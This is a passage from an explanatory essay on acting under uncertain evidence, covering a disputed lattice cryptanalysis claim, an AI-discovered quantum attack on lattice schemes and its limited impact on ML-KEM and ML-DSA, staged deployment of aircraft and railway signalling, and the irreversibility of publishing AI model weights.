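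In *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, Schneier (2024) first advised readers to be suspicious of the algorithm's speed because nobody could run it on a quantum computer. But Wu and Vidick needed only time to read, not a quantum computer, to find the mistake. The claim's importance also helped because it attracted experts who could check it.

A bank that used lattice encryption would have risked very little by waiting eight days before replacing it. An attacker could have recorded eight more days of encrypted messages, but could have read them later only if Chen's algorithm was right, someone improved it, and someone built a large quantum computer. Changing the encryption in a hurry could have introduced mistakes that an attacker could use at once, and Aaronson pointed out that there were few good alternatives to lattices.

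### When the theorem is proved but the danger is unclear

A similar decision came up at the end of November 2026, when Anthropic published a new quantum attack on lattice problems. According to News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026), an internal Claude model discovered the results, and they came with machine-checked proofs. Users didn't have to wait for readers to search nine steps for a mistake, but they still had to find out whether the theorems put their own systems at risk.

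Anthropic's attack on lattice encryption does not at present break NIST's two main lattice standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA (the final versions of Kyber and Dilithium). The theorem describes what happens as one number in the design, the degree, grows without limit, and in these standards the degree is always 256. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break them this way, which makes the new attack much slower than the old ones. The assessment was written by a group of cryptographers, some of whom had seen the results two weeks early. Anyone who read only that Anthropic had a verified proof of the attack might have thought the standards were broken.

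CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, expects sorting this out to take weeks or months, and advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now. Rushing to change keys or methods is more likely to expose their data than the new attack.

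For organisations that have not yet adopted the new standards, waiting means keeping older encryption. CIRG recommends that they continue with the change, since a quantum computer could break the older methods with far less effort than the new attack needs. It also recommends combining methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and building systems in which one method can be replaced quickly. A replaceable method costs more to set up, but it lets an organisation act on current evidence and switch methods if the evidence changes.

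### Starting with steps that people can undo

An official can often approve a small step first and use the results to decide on the next one. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how this could work for aircraft. Suppose engineers have examined a system's design and are 95 per cent confident it has no faults. If it then runs for some time without failing, they can expect it to run for about ten times as long again. After 10,000 hours of tests, they can justify 100,000 hours of flying, which might be the first year's use by a small fleet. That year's experience then supports a longer period with more aircraft.

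The earliest passengers take a greater risk than later ones, because less is known when they fly. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this acceptable as long as the risk is tolerable from the start. The method also assumes that the future will resemble the past, so a software update or a new kind of attacker can make the earlier evidence unreliable. Somebody must also watch for trouble and have the power to halt operation. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, but only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

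The railway official could accept weaker evidence for using the new signalling on one quiet branch line, with the old equipment still in place, than for using it nationally. A failure would put fewer people at risk, and the railway could switch back the same day. The official should choose a branch with a tunnel, because a year without trouble on a line without one would be no evidence that position reports work in tunnels.

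Bloomfield and Rushby warn that learning from failures is not directly suitable where the first failure could be irreversible or threaten humanity's survival. An AI company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, although it cannot undo harm the model has already done. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it cannot get them back. A safety argument with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong might be good enough for a limited trial on the company's computers but far too weak to justify publishing the weights.
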